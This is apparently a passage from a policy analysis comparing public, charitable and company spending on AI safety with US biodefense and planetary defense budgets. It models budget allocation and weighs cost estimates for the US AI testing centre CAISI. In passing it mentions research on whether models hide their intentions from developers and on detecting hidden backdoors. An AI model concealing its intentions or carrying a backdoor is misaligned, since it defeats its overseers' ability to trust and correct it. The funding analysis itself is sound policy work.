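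Where the £165m is counted matters much more for the AI total than for the biodefense total. If the government spends it evenly over three years, it comes to £55m (about $74m) a year. If AISI's new money is also spread over three years, the institute would have about $107m in US FY2027, and adding the initiative would raise that by 69 per cent. The same $74m would add about 1 per cent to $6.9bn of US biodefense spending.

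### Credits and free computing

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the UK's planned AI biosecurity lab up to £200m in kind. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer, OpenAI will provide £100m of computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100m of credits, model access and technical support. The £300m in the headline of Paul's *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics* includes both these contributions and the government's £100m in cash.

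A credit lets the lab use a company's models free up to a stated value, and there are at least three ways to price it.

The first is the stated value, presumably based on what customers pay. This is the easiest to find and almost always the highest.

Credits cost Anthropic less than their face value. Its computing and infrastructure expenses were 55 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). Those expenses include developing new models, so running existing ones costs less than 55p per £1 of sales on average. At that rate, £100m of credits would cost Anthropic less than £55m even if the lab used them all.

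The credits may be worth even less to the lab. If it would otherwise have spent £20m of its own money on AI models, the credits free up that £20m for other things. Any credits beyond that pay for experiments the lab did not consider worth buying at full price. The lab also can't use them to pay a biologist's salary or equip a laboratory.

It is best to list in-kind contributions separately from the cash total, keeping "up to" where the donor used it. The lab's entry would then show £100m in cash and up to £200m in credits.

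The AI Security Institute (AISI) also receives support in kind through its priority use of national supercomputers. It values the computing at more than £1.5bn, but many other researchers use the same machines, and priority only moves AISI up the queue. If the machines lasted five years and AISI used 5 per cent of their capacity, its share would be worth about £15m a year, a quarter of its planned budget. The 5 per cent is only an assumption, but the calculation suggests that free computing could matter to AISI even if its share is worth far less than £1.5bn.

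Companies also give AISI access to models before release, which has no market price. Older programmes receive similar help, such as the Space Force observations that NASA uses. It is therefore fairer to exclude in-kind support for every programme than to count it only for AI.

### Charitable funders

The most detailed count of charitable money is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest. Its figures for eleven funders add up to about $550m in 2025 and an expected $1.8bn in 2026.

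| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400m | $1,000m | **Missing** |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Amount moved in the first half, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate from a $1bn plan covering all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The funder's stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Middle of a planned $20m–40m |
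| Six smaller funders | About $20m–30m | About $50m–60m | Mostly stated plans and estimates |

The 2025 column is more reliable, though still incomplete. Coefficient Giving's $400m covers only the grants it has made public, out of roughly $1bn in total giving. Three funders account for nearly all the growth expected in 2026. The bulletin's AI safety figure for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate based on $130m in announced grants and a plan to give away $1bn across several causes. Foundations may also pay out large commitments over several years, so $1.8bn of grants does not mean that researchers will spend $1.8bn in 2026.

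The total may count some money more than once. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, and a donor who follows its advice might give through another fund on the list. Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders, gets its initial money partly from Jaan Tallinn, who also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and from Dustin Moskovitz, a main source of Coefficient Giving's money. The compilers think such overlaps don't change the overall picture much. Removing both Longview and Lightcone Commons, which surely overcorrects, would leave about $490m for 2025 and $1.4bn for 2026.

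The charities' own definitions of AI safety vary too. The OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Macroscopic also funds work on the welfare of AI systems. A strict count of efforts to prevent serious harm would leave out some of this work, but the published totals don't list it separately.

### Safety work inside AI companies

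Company spending is probably the largest part of the broad definition, and nobody outside the companies can check it.

Safety spending is hard to define in large part because the same training can make a model both safer and easier to sell. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce highly rated ones. This makes the model less likely to give dangerous instructions, but also more polite and better at following requests, which customers pay for. If a company spent $100m on research that served only safety and $400m on training like this, its safety spending would be $100m, $300m or $500m depending on whether it counted none, half or all of the training cost.

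We can apply a version of the earlier test by asking whether a company that cared only about sales would have paid for the work anyway. It would have paid for most of the training that makes a model pleasant to use, but it might not have paid to find out whether the model hides its intentions from its developers. Much of the work falls between these two cases, because a model that embarrasses its owner is bad for business.

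Anthropic has published the clearest figure so far. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that about 6 per cent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. Anthropic called the figure conservative because it counted computing as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

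EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the week as 13 to 20 July. It differs from Soni's article on another of Anthropic's figures, 12 per cent. Soni took this to be the safety share of computing in research that AI carries out itself, whereas the EconoTimes article presented it as AI-driven research's share of all research computing. The 6 per cent figure is safer to use.

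Converting the 6 per cent into dollars requires guessing how Anthropic divides its computing between research and serving customers. Its computing and infrastructure cost $7.33bn in 2025, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, and $8.95bn in the first half of 2026. The table doubles the half-year figure to get an annual rate.

| Assumed research share of computing | Safety computing at 2025 costs | Safety computing at the 2026 rate |
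|---|---|---|
| 25% | $110m | $270m |
| 50% | $220m | $540m |
| 75% | $330m | $810m |

These estimates apply one week's proportion to a whole year and leave out safety researchers' salaries. Even so, they suggest that one company's safety computing may cost several times the combined budgets of AISI and CAISI.

Companies going public have to publish audited accounts, but Anthropic's draft prospectus didn't disclose what it had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express. Accounting rules require a company to report its costs by broad type but don't define safety research, so an auditor would have no standard to check a company's figure against. Companies decide for themselves which projects count, and they have an interest in reporting a large number because customers, regulators and potential recruits like to see one.

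Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measures like the 6 per cent, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators could check how the company classified its projects, but comparisons between companies would still need a shared definition of safety spending.

Counting people instead of money raises the same problem. In the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a reader asked why the list of non-technical safety organisations included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI, which also have safety or governance teams. The author agreed to add more AI companies and said he had guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on AI safety.

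### Published totals for the whole field

Few estimates of total safety spending exist. *Safety Spending at Scale*, from the EA Crux Project's wiki-style reference site, estimates $700m to $1.25bn for 2025.

| Source of money | Estimate for 2025 | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | $400m–700m | Includes reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| Charitable funders | $150m–250m | Well below the funder bulletin's $550m |
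| Governments | $100m–200m | Includes military work |
| Universities | $50m–100m | Probably overlaps with grants in the two rows above |

Each of the four rows is a rough estimate, so the range is less precise than their exact sum makes it look. Another page on the same site, EA Crux Project's *Planning for Frontier Lab Scaling*, puts charitable spending at about $500m a year, at least twice the amount in the table. The higher figure is more believable because it is close to the total for the individual funders the bulletin lists. The government row fits the middle definition reasonably well, since AISI and CAISI alone had nearly $100m.

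A better total for 2025 would use the funder bulletin for charities and leave out universities, because most of their safety money comes from grants. Adding $95m to $150m of public money, about $550m from charities and the site's $400m to $700m for companies gives about $1.0bn to $1.4bn. The company estimate is still the least reliable of the three.

If company spending stays at its 2025 level, expected charitable money alone raises the 2026 total to between $2.3bn and $2.6bn. Company spending has probably grown a good deal, given the rise in Anthropic's computing costs, so the true figure could be much higher. Some charities may also give less than they planned, which would lower the total.

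### Widening the older programmes

For biodefense, BARDA's budget is a fair match for a dedicated institute's, but a middle definition also has to include other public money for protection against biological attacks and outbreaks. No current total is available for the whole US government, so the best substitute is the health department's plan for medical countermeasures, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. ASPR puts the department's FY2025 appropriation for this work at $6.7bn.

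| Health department body | FY2025 | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | $2,852m | Basic and early clinical research |
| BARDA, all three lines | $2,148m | Late development and first purchases |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $980m | Storing and replacing supplies |
| CDC | $440m | Disease surveillance and laboratory testing |
| Food and Drug Administration | $261m | Review and approval of products |

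BARDA's budget line was 15 per cent of this total. The National Institutes of Health, which the earlier comparison with AISI left out, had almost three times as much as BARDA.

DTRA's biological and chemical work with partner countries adds about $244m, bringing the total to roughly $6.9bn. This is a minimum because ASPR excludes the military's own medical countermeasures, biosurveillance by the Department of Veterans Affairs, its own programme to strengthen supply chains, and emergency supplemental money, which can exceed the regular budget in a pandemic.

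The $6.9bn may include too much NIH spending, because NIH would do some of its research on how infections work and how immune systems respond even if nobody feared an attack or a pandemic. NIST's general AI research likewise passes the middle definition's test only in part. Leaving out all NIH spending would reduce the total to about $4.1bn.

The planetary defense total barely changes. The OSIRIS-APEX mission adds $20m to NASA's estimated $340m for FY2026, which brings the middle total to about $360m. That figure leaves out the asteroid-related shares of spending on the Rubin Observatory and the Space Force telescope, which are unknown but probably modest beside the cost of NEO Surveyor.

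### The ratio under each definition

The next table compares spending under equally broad definitions. The strict version of the middle definition excludes NIST's general AI research and all of NIH's work. The generous version includes both, along with the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

| Definition | AI safety | Biodefense | Biodefense dollars per AI dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, US only | $10m | $1,050m | 105 |
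| Narrow, UK and US institutes | $94.5m | $1,050m | 11 |
| Middle, strict | $94.5m | $4.1bn | 43 |
| Middle, generous | $150m | $6.9bn | 46 |
| Broad, 2025 | $1.0bn–1.4bn | At least $6.9bn | At least 5 to 7 |
| Broad, 2026 | $2.3bn–2.6bn | At least $6.9bn | At least 2.6 to 3 |

The ratio of biodefense to AI safety spending for the US and UK together quadruples between the narrow and middle definitions, because AISI and CAISI hold most of the known public money for AI safety, while BARDA's budget line is about a sixth of the public money for biodefense. Comparing the institutes with that line therefore makes the two efforts look much closer in size than they are. The middle ratios are also too low, because they include British AI money but no British biodefense money. For the US alone, the ratio is about 410 to 1 in the strict version and about 125 to 1 in the generous version.

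The strict and generous versions of the middle definition give almost the same result for the two countries together, 43 and 46, but this is partly luck. Using a generous figure on one side and a strict one on the other gives results from 27 to 73.

Under the broad definition, the ratio falls to single figures, mainly because charities and AI companies spend far more on AI safety than governments do. The biodefense figure in those rows still includes only public money. Drug companies pay for part of the development of many vaccines and treatments, and charities fund research on epidemic diseases, but totals for both are missing. Including them would raise the ratio by an unknown amount.

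The broad definition also reverses the order of AI safety and planetary defense. NASA's planetary defense programme and OSIRIS-APEX have about 3.8 times as much funding as AISI and CAISI together. With charities and companies included, AI safety had roughly three to four times as much as planetary defense in 2025. These figures leave out private money for asteroid searches, which would have to total hundreds of millions of dollars a year to change the order.

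Mismatched definitions cause much larger errors. Each cell in the table divides the biodefense figure by the AI figure, using the midpoints of the broad ranges.

| AI safety figure | Against BARDA's own line ($1,050m) | Against US public biodefense ($6.9bn) |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, $10m | 105 | 690 |
| AISI and CAISI, $94.5m | 11 | 73 |
| Broad, 2025, $1.2bn | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Broad, 2026, $2.5bn | 0.4 | 2.8 |

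A campaigner for more AI testing could compare CAISI's budget with all public spending on countermeasures and say that the US spends 690 times as much on biodefense as on AI safety. An opponent could compare the broad 2026 figure with BARDA's own budget line and say that the world spends more than twice as much on AI safety as the US spends on BARDA's research. Both could cite real budget figures, but their ratios differ by a factor of about 1,600.

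News stories sometimes make a similar mistake with company accounts. CNA ended its list of British measures by noting that Anthropic alone had more than $12bn in operating expenses the previous year. Most of that money paid for building and running commercial models. A closer comparison for AISI's budget is Anthropic's safety spending, which was perhaps a few hundred million dollars.

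## What a difference in budgets can and cannot show

CAISI is probably underfunded, but its small size beside BARDA or NASA's planetary defense programme is weak evidence for that. Estimates of what its work would cost are better evidence, and they run from $26m a year for a basic version of the centre to $155m for the most ambitious one, compared with the $10m ceiling that Congress set. A larger budget would not have solved all of the centre's problems in 2026, because White House officials stopped it from publishing its assessments and its tests had little influence on the government's decisions.

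### The argument from the gap

The argument often appears as a single ratio, such as the 105 to 1 between BARDA's line and CAISI's ceiling. Written out, it has three premises:

- The risk from advanced AI is at least comparable to the risks from pandemics, weapons of mass destruction and asteroids.
- Governments should fund protection in proportion to risk.
- The AI institutes could use more money well.

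If all three are true, and the older programmes have roughly the right budgets, then the institutes are underfunded.

The claim about comparable risk is hard to check. Astronomers can estimate from craters and telescope surveys that an object at least 140 metres across hits Earth roughly once every 10,000 to 20,000 years, and pandemics have a long historical record. AI disasters have no such record, so estimates depend on test results, smaller incidents and arguments about future systems. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cites evaluations that could not rule out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites the newer models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which are much better at carrying out large cyber attacks on their own. Estimating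 the probability of a catastrophe from these capabilities requires further assumptions about who would use the models and which defences would hold, and reasonable people make very different ones.

### Why budgets should not simply follow risk

Suppose a government has a fixed sum B to divide among several programmes. Programme i gets a budget Bᵢ and averts harm equal to Vᵢ × ln(Bᵢ), where ln is the natural logarithm and Vᵢ combines the size of the risk with how far money can reduce it. Each doubling of a programme's budget then averts the same extra harm, whether from $10m to $20m or from $1bn to $2bn.

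The best split is the one where an extra dollar averts the same harm in every programme. If it averted more in one programme than in another, the government could do better by moving the dollar. An extra dollar in programme i averts Vᵢ/Bᵢ, so at the best split this has the same value, λ, for every programme:

Vᵢ/Bᵢ = λ, and therefore Bᵢ = Vᵢ/λ.

The budgets have to add up to B, which makes λ equal to the sum of all the V values divided by B. Hence

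Bᵢ = B × Vᵢ / (sum of all V).

Budgets should therefore be proportional to V, and not to risk alone. If two risks are the same size but the second is ten times harder to reduce, V could be 100 for the first and 10 for the second. A government with $1,100m should then spend $1,000m on the first and $100m on the second, because at that split an extra $1m would avert 0.1 units of harm in either programme. Spending $550m on each would avert about 60 fewer units in the first programme and only 17 more in the second.

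Two equal risks can rightly have budgets that differ tenfold, so the ratio between two budgets doesn't show by itself that the smaller one is too small.

Under the same formula, the argument from the gap doesn't need AI risk to be "at least comparable". BARDA's and CAISI's budgets are in the right proportion only if BARDA's V is 105 times CAISI's. If AI risk is a tenth as large as the risks BARDA covers, and money reduces it only a fifth as well, CAISI's V is one-fiftieth of BARDA's. That would justify $21m for CAISI, twice what it has.

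By the formula, taking $17m from BARDA's line to raise CAISI from $10m to the $27m that the administration requested would avert more harm overall unless BARDA's V were more than about 61 times CAISI's. Congress funds the two in separate bills, so it would not make that trade directly. CAISI and NASA do share a bill, and in FY2026 Congress gave NASA's NEO Surveyor telescope $33.7m more than the administration had requested. That increase was over three times CAISI's $10m ceiling.

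These results assume, for convenience, that the harm averted grows with the logarithm of the budget. If it grew with the square root instead, the best budgets would be proportional to V squared. The risk that is ten times harder to reduce should then get a hundredth of the money, and the 105 to 1 gap would be right if BARDA's V were only about ten times CAISI's. If returns fell off faster than the logarithm implies, the best budgets would be closer together. There is little data on which curve describes AI testing.

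### Objections to the comparison

The most common objection is that the programmes do different things. BARDA pays for clinical trials and NASA is building a spacecraft, while the AI institutes mostly test and advise, which is cheaper. This is a good objection to the 105 to 1 ratio, but it can be met by picking out the parts of the older programmes that do similar work:

- The Food and Drug Administration judges products that other organisations make, much as CAISI does. Its work on medical countermeasures had $261m in FY2025, 26 times CAISI's ceiling and about three times AISI's budget.
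- NASA's ground-based search for asteroids monitors a hazard without building anything to stop it. It gets about $40m a year, four times CAISI's ceiling and half of AISI's budget.

CAISI is the smallest in both comparisons, while AISI falls between the two older programmes. The comparison is still imperfect because the Food and Drug Administration must by law review products and can refuse them, which requires lawyers and inspectors as well as scientists.

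Another objection is that AI companies already pay for much of the safety work. In the formula, Bᵢ should include all public and private spending to reduce a risk, and the several hundred million dollars a year that companies spend make each additional public dollar less valuable.

However, companies' own tests are only a partial substitute for government testing. A company has a commercial reason to release its model, does not normally test its competitors' unreleased models, and may lack the classified knowledge to judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct. The Institute for Progress also notes that companies keep much of what they know about their models' capabilities secret. Its plans for CAISI assign few staff to general capability tests because industry already does these well. It seems right to treat company spending this way, as a reason for government to skip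 some tasks and concentrate on others.

The older agencies' budgets may also be too large or too small. BARDA's $1,050m owes a lot to the previous year's figure, past emergencies and bargaining between the parties, and Congress did not work it out from an estimate of risk. The people who plan BARDA's programmes put its needs at nearly eight times the latest request, while the White House wants to cut its budget. The gap between BARDA's budget and CAISI's understates CAISI's shortfall if BARDA has too little money and exaggerates it if BARDA has too much.

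Three separate programmes are all much larger than CAISI, but this is weak evidence that CAISI is underfunded, even if Congress is unlikely to have overfunded all three. Much of DTRA's budget goes to nuclear work, and the planetary defense budget is near the peak of spending on one telescope. It is more useful to ask what the AI institutes do with their money now and what they would do with more.

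### What the institutes produce

AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models. It also maintains Inspect, a free software platform for running such tests, which other evaluators use and DSIT describes as an international reference point.

CAISI's and AISI's test counts are not directly comparable because the two bodies count different things. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give CAISI access to models before release, and that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. That count would make CAISI seem far more productive than AISI, with about an eighth of the money, but one model can go through several evaluations, and an evaluation can be a quick check of one skill or months of work.

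Companies' own documents give a better idea of the quality of testing. Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and how it was tested. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. This suggests that AISI's money pays for deeper testing, but it isn't conclusive, because CAISI may have reported findings privately and companies choose what to put in their cards.

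### Problems that money would not fix

In June 2026, White House officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally. ABC News reported that it had still not resumed publishing in November, when members of Congress had been asking about the halt for three months.

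The halt in publishing weakens the administration's case for more money, because NIST's main target for the extra $16m was to publish twice as many testing reports. More staff could still test more models, but the public, other researchers and most companies would not see the results.

The centre also has little authority. Officials briefed its director, Chris Fall, on the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before the Commerce Department restricted them, and his staff seem to have tested the model involved only days earlier. Transformer reported that the decision came out of a contest between the president's advisers, in which those tests had little influence. No law requires the government or AI companies to act on CAISI's findings. According to Hindustan Times, a White House national security memo issued around the time of the publishing halt mentioned security officials in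 its section on AI threats but not CAISI.

AISI has much more money, but it too depends on companies choosing to share their models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, and doubling AISI's budget would not have changed that. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

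Testing methods are another limit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that there is no settled science of assessing the most advanced models. Models reach the top scores on benchmarks, evaluators fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate issued on one date is weak evidence about a system that keeps changing. More money could help by paying for research. The Institute for Progress thinks that work on detecting hidden backdoors and resisting attacks could absorb many more staff before the returns fell much. But a larger research budget is not guaranteed to produce reliable tests within a year or two.

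### When a larger budget would add authority

Money and authority are hard to separate under some of the proposed laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each advanced model before release but could not block it. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish on time.

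The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, has a similar deadline. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

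When reviews have a deadline, the number of staff limits how many models an institute can review at once. Suppose five companies each release a model every two months, and each review occupies ten testers for 30 days. The institute would do 30 reviews a year, with about 2.5 under way at a time on average, and would need 25 testers. If all five companies released models in the same month, it would need 50 testers, far more than CAISI's $10m could pay for once benefits and running costs are included. A company could therefore try to avoid scrutiny by releasing its model in a busy month.

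Under the present voluntary system, extra money has a smaller effect. President Trump's executive order of 2 June directed agencies to develop a framework under which developers may offer the government up to 30 days of early access, and it explicitly states that the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing. More staff would help CAISI make better use of that access if companies offered it.

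### Estimates of how much CAISI needs

Several organisations and politicians have put a figure on the budget CAISI ought to have.

| Source | Yearly cost | Setup cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26m | None given | Costs of a reduced list of tasks |
| Administration's FY2027 request | $27m | None given | NIST's costing of new posts, equipment and contracts |
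| Institute for Progress, full version | $84m | None given | Costs of all the centre's assigned tasks |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67m–155m | $155m–275m | 80 to 150 technical staff and a secure computing facility |
| Representative Jay Obernolte | Close to $100m | None given | His own judgement |

The Institute for Progress has the most detailed method. It took the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the commerce secretary gave CAISI, then estimated the staff needed for each. It assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the main federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, or about $350,000 per person. In the full version, the tasks cost $52m, including $24.6m for the largest group, developing tests and standards. Management and support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing bring the total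 to $84m.

At $350,000 each, $52m would pay for about 149 people, close to the top of the range in the Federation of American Scientists memo. The estimate may count some running costs twice, because the 1.8 multiplier already includes them and the estimate adds another 10 per cent for overheads. But it sets aside only about $5m for computing, which may be too little if the centre wants to run long tests on AI agents. The institute describes the $84m as "at least" what CAISI needs in one place and as "up to" in another.

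The estimate for CAISI almost exactly matches AISI's $84.5m for FY2026, but the match isn't independent evidence, because the institute used AISI's staffing to check its estimates. If AISI were too large or too small for its job, the estimate for CAISI would probably be too.

The institute also says the US would spend $850m a year if it devoted the same fraction of government spending to its centre as Britain does. That seems too high, because AISI receives £41 of every £1m of UK public spending, and the same share of US federal spending would be about $306m. The $850m may come from a narrower total for British spending that excludes items such as pensions and debt interest.

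The Federation of American Scientists memo covers a more ambitious body, "CAISI+", which would also warn the president about AI emergencies. Much of the setup cost is for a computing facility secure enough to resist theft by foreign governments, so that the centre could hold copies of companies' models. Spread over the five years for which the memo proposes that Congress authorize the centre, the setup cost adds $31m to $55m a year, for a total of $98m to $210m a year. The facility's cost does not fit the smooth curve in the formula, because spending half as much on it would leave the models unprotected.

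Obernolte told a hearing in July that the need would be "closer to $100 million a year". But he had earlier withdrawn his amendment for that amount because nobody could yet know the exact figure, according to FedScoop. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the same committee, said she would have supported the amendment.

Support for a larger CAISI budget comes from unusually varied sources. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, says that $15m, CAISI's total including its technology loan, is too little for reliable and systematic testing. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, but it has its own reasons, since it would rather be tested by CAISI than by a security agency. Most of these supporters already favoured a stronger CAISI, and advocates' estimates tend to run high. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI needs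 more resources, and his view counts for more because he serves an administration that wants to cut most of NIST.

None of these estimates would bring CAISI's budget close to those of the older programmes. At $84m, it would still have less than a twelfth of the money in BARDA's line. Under the logarithmic formula, the first $17m of new money, which would take the centre from $10m to $27m, would add almost as much value as the next $57m. The case for the administration's request is therefore much stronger than the case for the larger sums, whose value depends on how many experts CAISI can hire and whether anyone acts on its findings.

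### The case for a narrow mission

Some supporters of more funding want CAISI to keep doing roughly what it does now. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine *City Journal*, argues that the centre has the right focus and needs more capacity. When the centre was renamed CAISI in 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a piece by MacKenzie quoting its president, Brad Carson, who welcomed the centre's focus on security vulnerabilities and model testing.

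The practical argument is that a small budget pays for few people. At $350,000 per person, $10m pays for about 29. If CAISI divided them among its tasks in the proportions the Institute for Progress suggests, two would bring AI expertise into government, 13 or 14 would develop tests and standards, seven or eight would run tests and follow AI progress, and five or six would work with industry and foreign governments. Teams this small would struggle whenever someone left. A centre that concentrated on testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks could at least do that well.

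There is also a political argument for keeping the centre's duties narrow. Testing for national security risks has kept support in both parties, and the centre survived a change of president partly because the new administration could present its work as national security testing. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models, and a centre with wider duties would attract more opposition of this kind. Companies may also share unreleased models more readily with a body that can't punish them.

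Third Way draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Companies can leave a voluntary arrangement whenever it becomes inconvenient, so Third Way wants a mandatory review that could stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. That would make CAISI, or whichever agency did the work, more like the Food and Drug Administration, and its budget would have to cover appeals, legal work and meeting firm deadlines.

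Congress could also keep CAISI's role narrow by giving some of the work to others. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that writing the safety specifications, running the infrastructure and carrying out the evaluations be separate functions with separate funding. Gottheimer's bill would put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of the reviews for cyber, biological and chemical threats. If Congress passed it, CAISI might need far less than $84m, because the NSA would do much of the testing included in that estimate.
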